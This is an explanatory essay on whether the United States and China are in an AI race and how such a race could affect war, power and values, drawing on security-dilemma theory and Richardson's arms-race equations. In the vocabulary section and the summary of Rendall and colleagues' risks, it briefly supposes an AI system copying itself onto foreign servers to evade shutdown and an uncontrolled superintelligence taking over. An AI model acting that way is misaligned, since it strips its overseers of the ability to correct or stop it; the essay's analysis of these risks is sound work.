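# AI Races Between Great Powers: Effects on War, Power and Values

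## What the race is said to be about, and who is in it

In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, each side speeds up because it believes that being first matters and that its rival is trying to be first. Most people who use the phrase "AI race" mean one between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects some of the American statements. President Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended trying to reach human-level AI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

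If such a race is under way, or if talk of it brings one about, could it cause a war? Which states, companies and people would gain or lose power? Whose values would shape the institutions that govern afterwards? The answers depend heavily on what the competitors are trying to build. A race to sell the best translation software would matter to hardly anyone except shareholders. The worry is about far stronger systems, and the vocabulary for discussing them comes partly from computer science and partly from international relations.

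### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. A chess engine doesn't qualify, however well it plays, but a system that could draft a contract, debug a payroll program and plan a chemistry experiment, each as well as a good professional, would be well on the way. Definitions vary. Rendall and his co-authors set the standard at the most competent humans, while a few writers maintain that AGI has already arrived. A claim that a country has reached AGI is therefore unclear unless it specifies the definition used.

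Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Such a system could, for example, finish in a week a weapons programme that would take a national laboratory decades. US officials also use the word for AI in general, but writers on AI races use it in the strict sense. Many of them expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because an AI that can do AI research can help build a better AI researcher, which can then do the same. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production, which take time.

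Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they reject. For example, a system might have copied itself onto servers in several countries, so that switching off one data centre would not stop it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) use a similar definition in *The Manhattan Trap*. They add that many AI scientists and companies take the possibility seriously but disagree about how hard a superintelligence would be to control.

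The other terms are much older. A great power is a state strong enough to shape events well beyond its own region, and that other states cannot ignore. Britain was one in the nineteenth century, and the United States and China are now. The balance of power is the distribution of strength among such states. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia combined to restore it when Napoleon's France threatened to dominate Europe. Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain, as when each Cold War superpower refrained from attacking the other because it expected an attack in return.

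Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. The usual example is the missile submarine, which is hard to find and can still fire after an attack has destroyed the bases at home. Some strategists fear that advanced AI could undermine this capability by locating the submarines.

States also have no authority above them that could enforce their promises, a condition scholars call anarchy. International courts exist, but they have no officers to enforce their rulings. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over its support for rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and then vetoed the United Nations Security Council resolution that called for compliance. China holds the same veto. A promise to slow AI development therefore lasts only while each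 side finds it worth keeping, or can detect and punish a breach. Two governments that would both prefer to go slowly may each hesitate to slow down first.

### The contestants

The US and Chinese governments are the obvious rivals, though scholars dispute whether China is racing for superintelligence at all. Companies rather than governments build the leading systems, which makes this contest unlike the one for the atomic bomb. In the United States the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Each company competes with firms in its own country as well as in the other, so some of the hurry would remain even if the two governments had good relations.

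Companies and governments do not always want the same thing. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the leading laboratories to slow down together, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Trump disagreed, as did Jensen Huang, who ran the chip designer Nvidia.

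Nvidia is part of the race because it designs most of the specialised processors used to train frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Training one takes many thousands of these processors working together. Nvidia doesn't manufacture them itself. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does, chiefly in Taiwan, by building up circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. For the finest layers, TSMC needs machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML relies on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, and South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processors. China has its own chip designers and factories, including Huawei and SMIC, but export controls keep them from getting ASML's most advanced machines, and they trail TSMC.

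This chain makes the Netherlands, South Korea and above all Taiwan more important to the contest than their size would suggest. A new chip factory takes years to build, so nobody could quickly replace the Taiwanese plants if a war or blockade shut them. China claims Taiwan as its territory. The United States sells Taiwan arms and has long left open whether it would fight to defend the island. Rendall and his co-authors think that an AI race would worsen this dispute and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

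### Where AI stands in late 2026

The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long people need to do them, then measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated this work on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) relays the result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, which calls for judgment, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable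 Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trend implies. He has a point about selection, since developers can most easily train models on tasks that a computer can mark.

Estimates of how much AI research AI itself does at OpenAI and Anthropic rely largely on the companies' own data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the core ideas behind its latest models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких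 исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. METR, an outside assessor, used Anthropic's data and benchmark index to assess that company, and found that scores on the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. It estimated that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast overall, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic's employees put their own productivity gain at about twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

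### How the idea of a dangerous race developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known early form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggested that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep them from catching up. Rivals who believed this would have reason to hurry and to skimp on safety. In this account, a large prize and a close competitor are enough to create the danger, even if no one acts with malice.

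Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the political scientist Allan Dafoe later led a group on the politics of AI. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe warned that AI could be "profoundly destabilizing" for international politics. His research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), defines a technology race as a situation in which the gains from being ahead of others are large. Competitors then have strong incentives to give up other things they value, such as safety, transparency and democracy, for a better chance of leading.

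Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a tyranny very hard to overthrow. Great powers could go to war, either to prevent a shift in power or because a crisis moved too fast for people to manage. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, which Dafoe thinks is more likely if laboratories and countries are racing, since safety work takes time and money. Finally, and more slowly, actors who repeatedly have to choose between what they value and what keeps them competitive may end up with little of what they value.

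The opposite case gained support in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, urged the United States to compete hard for superintelligence. He feared that the technology could entrench totalitarian rule, and he argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, while one with a close rival could not. The argument is serious, and it shares Bostrom's premise that a close race is dangerous.

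Katzke and Futerman replied in 2025 that if superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, a system that escaped control would have that advantage too, which undermines the case for racing. They take no position on how likely such an escape is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy, and that espionage might soon erase the winner's lead.

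By 2025 the subject had reached mainstream security studies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned jointly by Perry World House and the RAND Corporation, includes an essay in which the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the strategic relationship more stable. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* looks beyond AI and finds that rivalry between great powers tends to raise the risks of war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technologies. Its researchers say they are unsure how large these effects are and, in some cases, whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk.

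Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung brought much of this together in October 2026. They address mainly the United States and name three risks of racing.

- **Being overtaken.** At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the side that started the race. A government that provokes a rival into an all-out effort may lose to it.
- **Triggering a war.** A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments could each expect to win a fight. Either might also come to fear that the balance of power was about to move against it for good.
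- **Losing control of AI.** A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. A superintelligence that nobody controlled could take that place instead.

They regard the first two as familiar from past arms races and the third as new. The third matters most to their argument because it is the only loss Washington and Beijing would share, and so the only one that gives both a selfish reason to hold back.

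James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that anyone can usefully define something that by hypothesis we cannot conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors answer that viruses, too, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be real. The reply shows that an unimaginable danger can exist, but not how probable this one is. They rely instead on the size of the stakes, arguing that with human survival in question, it would be foolish to ignore the warnings even if they are probably unfounded.

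By the same reasoning, someone who thinks a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction may conclude that even a modest chance of a rival's victory justifies racing. The disagreement then depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, especially how much racing lowers the chance of being overtaken and how much it raises the chance of losing control of AI.

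## Whether the United States and China are racing

Arguments for racing to superintelligence usually assume that China is already trying to build it first. People who study Chinese policy disagree about whether China is doing this. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "AI race" means, since the term can refer to several different contests.

### What would count as a race

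In ordinary commercial rivalry, companies such as Toyota and Volkswagen compete hard for customers, but neither expects one good year to shut the other out permanently. In a military build-up, states respond to one another's forces, and the AI involved may be modest, such as software that can steer a drone but not draft a contract. A contest to adopt technology widely has no finishing line. A country can benefit from putting AI into its factories, hospitals and tax offices even if a rival did so a year earlier, much as countries benefited from electricity without being the first to adopt it.

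A race to AGI or superintelligence differs from all of these because the contestants believe that whoever arrives first gets something the runner-up cannot have. We can test whether two countries are in such a race by asking whether they have the same goal, whether they believe that being first matters, and whether each speeds up in response to the other. The last is the hardest to establish, because a company may cite China when it asks for a permit for a data centre it was going to build anyway.

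The answers can also differ within one country. A government, its armed forces and its companies may each be in a different contest.

### The United States

The leading American companies openly aim to build AGI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. But these companies also compete with one another, so the amount they spend is weak evidence that they are responding to China.

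The US government's aims have shifted. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, senior officials under President Joe Biden came to believe that AGI was near, might arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to the first country to have it. They had already restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and they continued to focus on chips as a way to put pressure on China. They plainly thought being first mattered, but they worked at least as hard to slow China down as to speed America up.

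The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a state project in 2024, but the call had little immediate effect and no such project followed. *The Manhattan Trap* observed in January 2025 that most people in American politics still wanted to keep a general technological lead, which is a looser goal than reaching superintelligence first.

The Trump administration talks about a race more loudly, but its statements suggest that it means something different, a contest for market share. In the opening line of its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the tagline "Winning the Race", the administration declared that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. The plan's measures are mostly about building and selling: fewer regulations, faster permits for infrastructure, more government purchasing and wide adoption of American technology abroad. David Sacks,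 then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as Transformer reports. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion that AGI was close a harmful distraction that had in effect been "proven wrong".

The administration's chip policy fits that reading. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) recounts that in 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 processors to China, which annoyed many national security experts. It later allowed sales of the more capable H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently raced, and it's hard to see why anyone who expected the first superintelligence to decide world politics would sell a rival the chips to build it. Sacks argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better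 than a China with every reason to build its own chips. That argument makes sense if the goal is market share, but much less if the goal is to reach superintelligence first.

Trump's statements in 2026 do not settle whether the United States and China are racing. In September he wrote that "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", and he said that only China was happy about opposition to data centres. The same month he began to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The new phrase alone does not show a race to superintelligence, because his speeches may still be about chatbots and power stations.

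American politicians cite China when they decide how fast to go. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz ("America has to beat China in the AI race") and the Democrat Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China"). But politicians sometimes cite China in support of decisions they have already made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025, which was also the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump had been right, but R1 cannot have been the reason for a decision made the same day.

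The American response to China is clearest in the armed forces. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but that category includes many drones, so the figure is not comparable with the earlier ones. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". This looks like one side of an arms race, in which the Pentagon wants AI for planning, targeting and command whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

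### China

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Whether China meets that goal depends on how it compares with other countries, but it could do so without reaching any milestone first.

The Chinese government's main AI policy since August 2025 has been "AI Plus", a programme for spreading AI through the economy. It resembles "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to do the same with the internet. Transformer points out that the policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's chief economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and officials want it to raise productivity as the population ages. This evidence suggests that the government is racing to adopt AI as much to improve China's own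 economy as to compete with other countries.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the strongest case that China is pursuing AGI even when its plans don't mention it. It describes AGI as a top-priority project of the Communist Party and points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry backed when it opened in 2020. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) also treats AI Plus as part of the effort, because the policy ties the most capable models to industrial targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In this view, Chinese leaders see no need to choose between building AGI and spreading AI through the economy, since each helps the other.

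The two camps disagree partly about how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI. It can also mean "general-purpose AI", which might be no more than a model that handles many kinds of task. The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths" for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Transformer takes the cautious wording to suggest that the government has not committed itself to any particular approach. However, ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that while "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading in 2017, it has become harder to defend the idea that Beijing sees AI only as a source of economic growth.

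Spending and the use of chips are better evidence of a race than the words people use. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market flotation, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also had not moved to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state-led push for AGI would probably require. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that training language models with ever more computing power will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, thinks that an AGI would have to act in the physical world, and so does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. A shortage of chips may encourage this view, because a laboratory that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to look for another route.

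Alibaba is the main exception among the big companies. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. However, Alibaba also sells cloud computing and would want data centres anyway.

Chinese officials deny that they are racing, at least to foreigners. In June 2026 the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that "contest and rivalry" should not dominate AI, according to Anadolu's *China rejects AI rivalry, calls for cooperation* (2026). In September her colleague Guo Jiakun accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" and "malicious competition" after Amodei called for tighter chip controls, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance*. A country that was behind and wanted the controls lifted would say the same, so these denials are weak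 evidence about whether China is racing.

Statements for a domestic audience are more revealing and sound more competitive. *China also thinks AI could kill us* (Mint, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, presented AI in a September state media article as the main battleground of the country's rivalry with the United States. Xi Jinping has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. At a conference in July, he said that AI must always remain under human control, then criticised countries that stretch national security to cover AI, a veiled complaint about American chip controls. Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that they were still at least months behind and saw no reason to slow down.

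In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI systems might develop goals that threaten human survival during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI improving AI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, its publication in an official journal suggests that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached people close to the leadership.

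Chinese strategists write of "intelligentised" warfare, in which surveillance, command and unmanned weapons all use AI, and the government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". China publishes no figure for military spending on AI, so outsiders cannot compare its spending with the Pentagon's. The two militaries watch each other and want many of the same capabilities, so the label "arms race" suits them better than it suits the two civilian governments.

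There is fairly good evidence that the United States and China are competing over AI, both militarily and commercially. Chinese leaders badly want to catch up, and American export controls have made them more determined to do so with their own chips. There is much less evidence that they believe whoever builds superintelligence first would gain lasting dominance, or that they are organising the country to build it first.

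### Who tells the story of a Chinese race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, has gone furthest in arguing that Americans created the story of a race to superintelligence. His 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", concludes that the story that China is locked in such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

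In The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as the justification. They write that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and that most of the leaders' influential advisers doubt it is imminent and think today's methods probably won't be enough to reach it. They add that Beijing has worked on AI regulation and shown interest in co-operating on risks.

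"When the chips are down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how the justification spread. It treats technology companies, investors and foundations as power brokers who used the threat of China to win policies they wanted. Transformer's article, by one of the paper's authors, draws on that research and gives many of the cases. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models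 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

People also use the idea of a race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China to argue for strict chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." If the race can be used to justify both selling the chips and banning their sale, politicians who invoke it have not yet worked out what winning would involve.

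These cases show that many Americans had something to gain from the claim that the two countries are racing, but the claim could still be true. Rendall and colleagues allow that some of its promoters probably believe it. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, one speaker said that some people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race", though the speaker did not think this view drove most American policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case therefore depends on the evidence about China. The lobbying explains only why Washington might have believed in a race without much of that evidence.

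### The best replies

Published plans might not reveal a race, because governments can keep one secret. The Manhattan Project did not appear in published plans, and a government that hoped to surprise its rival would talk publicly about civilian uses of AI, such as in hospitals and factories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, holds that the two countries are racing to AGI and that the United States and its allies have no reliable way to track China's progress; Washington had not expected DeepSeek, for example. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, as one would expect if the government thought they knew something valuable.

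A secret project on the necessary scale would be hard to hide. It would need enormous numbers of chips, power stations to run them and several hundred researchers, who would have to stop publishing. Foreign analysts could miss a medium-sized programme quite easily, and perhaps a large one for a year or so. They would be less likely to miss a national effort that took chips away from Alibaba and its competitors. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race.

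Chinese companies' stated aims are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made AGI his goal, and Wu is aiming further, for superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The distinction matters because lasting dominance is supposed to come from superintelligence. Even so, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's description of 2025 now looks dated for the companies. It holds up better for the government, which has backed these firms without giving them a common deadline or pool of chips.

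*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Wu's announcement to argue that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". On this view, even a modest chance that China is racing should be enough to keep the United States racing, because losing would be so much worse than racing unnecessarily.

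The argument soundly supports better intelligence on Chinese laboratories, tighter security at American ones and perhaps a healthy lead. But it assumes that hurrying unnecessarily does little harm, which is false if American haste would bring China into a race it had not joined.

### How belief in a race could start one

Suppose China is not racing but American officials believe it is. They tighten chip controls, drop rules that might slow American companies and announce that they intend to dominate. Chinese officials see a rival trying to get permanently ahead. Those who wanted more spending and less caution now have better arguments, so China speeds up, and American officials take this as proof that it was racing all along.

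A government can decide to race even if it thinks its rival is probably not racing. Suppose each government most wants both countries to go slowly, and values that outcome at 4. It values racing alone at 3, racing together at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. A government that is certain its rival will hold back does best to hold back too. Now let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival racing. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing is therefore the better choice once *p* is above one third.

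If holding back while the other races looks catastrophic, with a payoff of, say, −5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one eighth. Weak evidence that the other is racing is then enough to make either government race. Once one of them acts on its suspicion, the other knows that its rival is racing.

The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the risk that racing ends in loss of control. Roussel and colleagues include that risk in a fuller model and find that if each state expects enough harm from it, each has a selfish reason to pause. They too stress that governments act on what they believe the stakes to be, and that they may overestimate or underestimate them.

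There are some signs that talk of a race is helping to create one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. One Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules, according to Transformer. American controls also contributed to Xi's drive for a self-sufficient AI industry, though Beijing wanted its own chips well before 2022. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, also warns that the race framing could make itself true, and is less concerned with whether it is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

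If a false American belief that China was racing had created a real race, the Chinese government's behavior should have changed. Beijing might pool chips from rival companies in a single project, set a date for AGI or superintelligence, or waive its own rules on releasing models. The order of events would matter most, because these steps would have to come after American moves. Officials would also have to cite those moves when arguing for the steps in private or to the Party. If the steps had begun earlier, or if Chinese leaders had taken them for their own reasons, the Americans would have been right that China was racing.

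DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI let anyone download many of their best models, and the Chinese government has encouraged this. Open release is a sensible way to win users and goodwill from second place, but it would be a strange choice for a country that expected the technology to give its owner lasting dominance. If Chinese laboratories caught up with American ones and then stopped releasing their models openly, a strategy of wide adoption would no longer explain their behaviour very well.

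## How arms races start and whether they cause wars

In an arms race, two or more states build up military power in response to one another. This can happen even if none of them wants anything that belongs to the others. When one state buys weapons to protect itself, another has to consider what those weapons could do to it, and buys more of its own. Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for situations like this, where the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. The United States and China could get into an AI arms race this way even if neither planned to attack.

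### Why defensive steps alarm other states

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that householders who fear burglars can put bars on their windows, which hinders only burglars, but states seldom have such a harmless option. For example, Britain depended on imports, so it needed a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade. The same ships could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

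Good intentions don't solve the problem, because leaders cannot bind their successors. A neighbour that trusts today's government still has to consider who might command its fleet in ten years.

Planning for the worst can also lead planners to overlook the best outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Britain and Russia were rivals. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. He thought that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He never mentioned that neither might build.

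Jervis thinks fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state can wait for clear evidence of a threat if it could survive being cheated, but not if one surprise attack could destroy it. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected almost certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. People who disagree about racing to superintelligence often disagree in the same way about how bad coming second would be.

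### When the dilemma is severe

Jervis uses two conditions to explain why the dilemma is worse at some times than at others. The first is whether attack is easier than defence. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, a state can restore its safety by adding less than its rival just added. The rival then adds less still, and the build-up fades out. If attack is cheaper, each response is larger than the last. Attack can also have the advantage because whichever side strikes first does better with the forces both already have. That makes a crisis more dangerous even if neither side is adding to its forces.

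The other condition is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Building only fortresses reveals something about a country's plans, because fortresses cannot cross a border. Building tanks reveals much less, since they can be used both to invade and to stop an invasion. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
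| **States cannot tell the two apart** | The most dangerous case. Even satisfied states have reason to strike first. Europe's leaders thought they lived here before 1914. | States alarm one another, but moderately, and can often find forces that suit both. Most of history comes closest to this. |
| **States can tell the two apart** | Satisfied states can avoid alarming one another, but an aggressor may still win. | The safest case. Jervis's nuclear example is two powers that rely on missile submarines neither can find. |

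Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the facts. Bismarck had won short wars with limited losses in the 1860s and 1870s, and Europe's governments expected the next war to be similar. In 1914 both sides therefore thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

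Offensive AI is hard to tell from defensive AI. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help an intruder exploit it. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but it looks much the same whether its chips are used to design drugs or choose targets. Jervis expects aggressors to give some warning, because offensive weapons usually take time to build and are hard to disguise. A government could put a civilian model to military use with much less warning, although it would still have to manufacture any drones or missiles it wanted the model to guide.

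Some offensive and defensive uses of AI can still be told apart. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said during the disarmament talks between the world wars that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that there can be clear cases on both sides of a blurred line. Software that repairs power stations' networks is fairly clearly defensive, while a system for tracking another country's missile submarines is much more threatening. Governments may therefore find it easier to judge a rival's uses of AI than the underlying model.

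Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence, and the answer may vary between fields. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), warns that if AI could locate a country's nuclear forces, that country might launch them in a crisis while it still could. Better decoys could reduce this danger by making the forces harder to find. In cyber operations, an attacker may need only one flaw, but defenders can search their own code first, an advantage they lose if they then take months to install the repair. If governments assume that attack has the advantage before this is known, they could repeat the mistake of 1914.

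### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, modeled arms races mathematically. He drove an ambulance in France during the First World War and worked on a trial weather forecast between tours at the front, according to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*. He later used differential equations, as he had for the forecast, to study how the war had started. Körner, a Cambridge mathematician, recounts that Richardson could not find a publisher for the resulting book, *Arms and Insecurity*, which appeared seven years after his death.

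Let *x* and *y* be two countries' stocks of arms. Richardson's model gives the speed at which each stock changes:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's stock of arms. The numbers *a* and *b* measure the burden of each country's own arms, which slows its buildup more as its stock grows. The numbers *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead each country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

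Suppose *g*, *h*, *a* and *b* all equal 1, both countries react mildly (*k* = *l* = 0.5), and both start with no arms. Each stock first grows at a rate of 1, because only the grievance term is above zero. When both stocks reach 1, the rate has fallen to 0.5 − 1 + 1, or 0.5. When both reach 2, it is 1 − 2 + 1, or zero, and the build-up stops. If a scare pushed both stocks to 3, they would drift back to 2.

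If both countries react more strongly, with *k* = *l* = 1.5, and nothing else changes, the build-up has no limit. When each has a stock of 2, the speed is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. When each has a stock of 10, it is 15 − 10 + 1 = 6. The speed keeps rising because each increase provokes a response that outweighs the added burden.

In general, the stocks settle if *kl* is smaller than *ab*. A race can therefore settle even when one country reacts strongly, if the other reacts weakly enough. With *k* = 0.5 and *l* = 1.5, the product *kl* is 0.75, and the stocks settle at 6 and 10, with the smaller stock held by the country that reacts less strongly.

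The burden of arming matters as much as the reaction to a rival. If *a* and *b* fall from 1 to 0.4 in the mild case, *ab* is only 0.16 while *kl* is still 0.25, so the same mild reactions produce a race without limit. This may be the model's most useful lesson for AI, because a data centre, unlike a battleship, can earn money from customers while it adds to a country's military potential. To the extent that customers pay for the build-up, one of the usual restraints on an arms race is weaker.

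PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, citing the economist Ron Smith, reports some evidence that models of this kind fit military spending by hostile neighbours such as India and Pakistan. Jervis thinks Richardson's theory also fits the years before 1914 well, because governments that expected short wars reacted sharply to one another's budgets.

The model does not include war, so a race without a ceiling could end in bankruptcy or a treaty as easily as in fighting. Its countries never look ahead or negotiate, and Richardson said he was describing what people would do if they did not stop to think. He also assumed that one number could represent a country's arms and that its rival would know the number. Those assumptions fit AI poorly, because a small improvement in method may be worth thousands of chips. The model also leaves out theft. Stafford and his colleagues note that a thief who steals the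 design of a physical weapon still has to build it, while stealing a cyberweapon's code provides the weapon itself. One country's progress could then add directly to its rival's stock.

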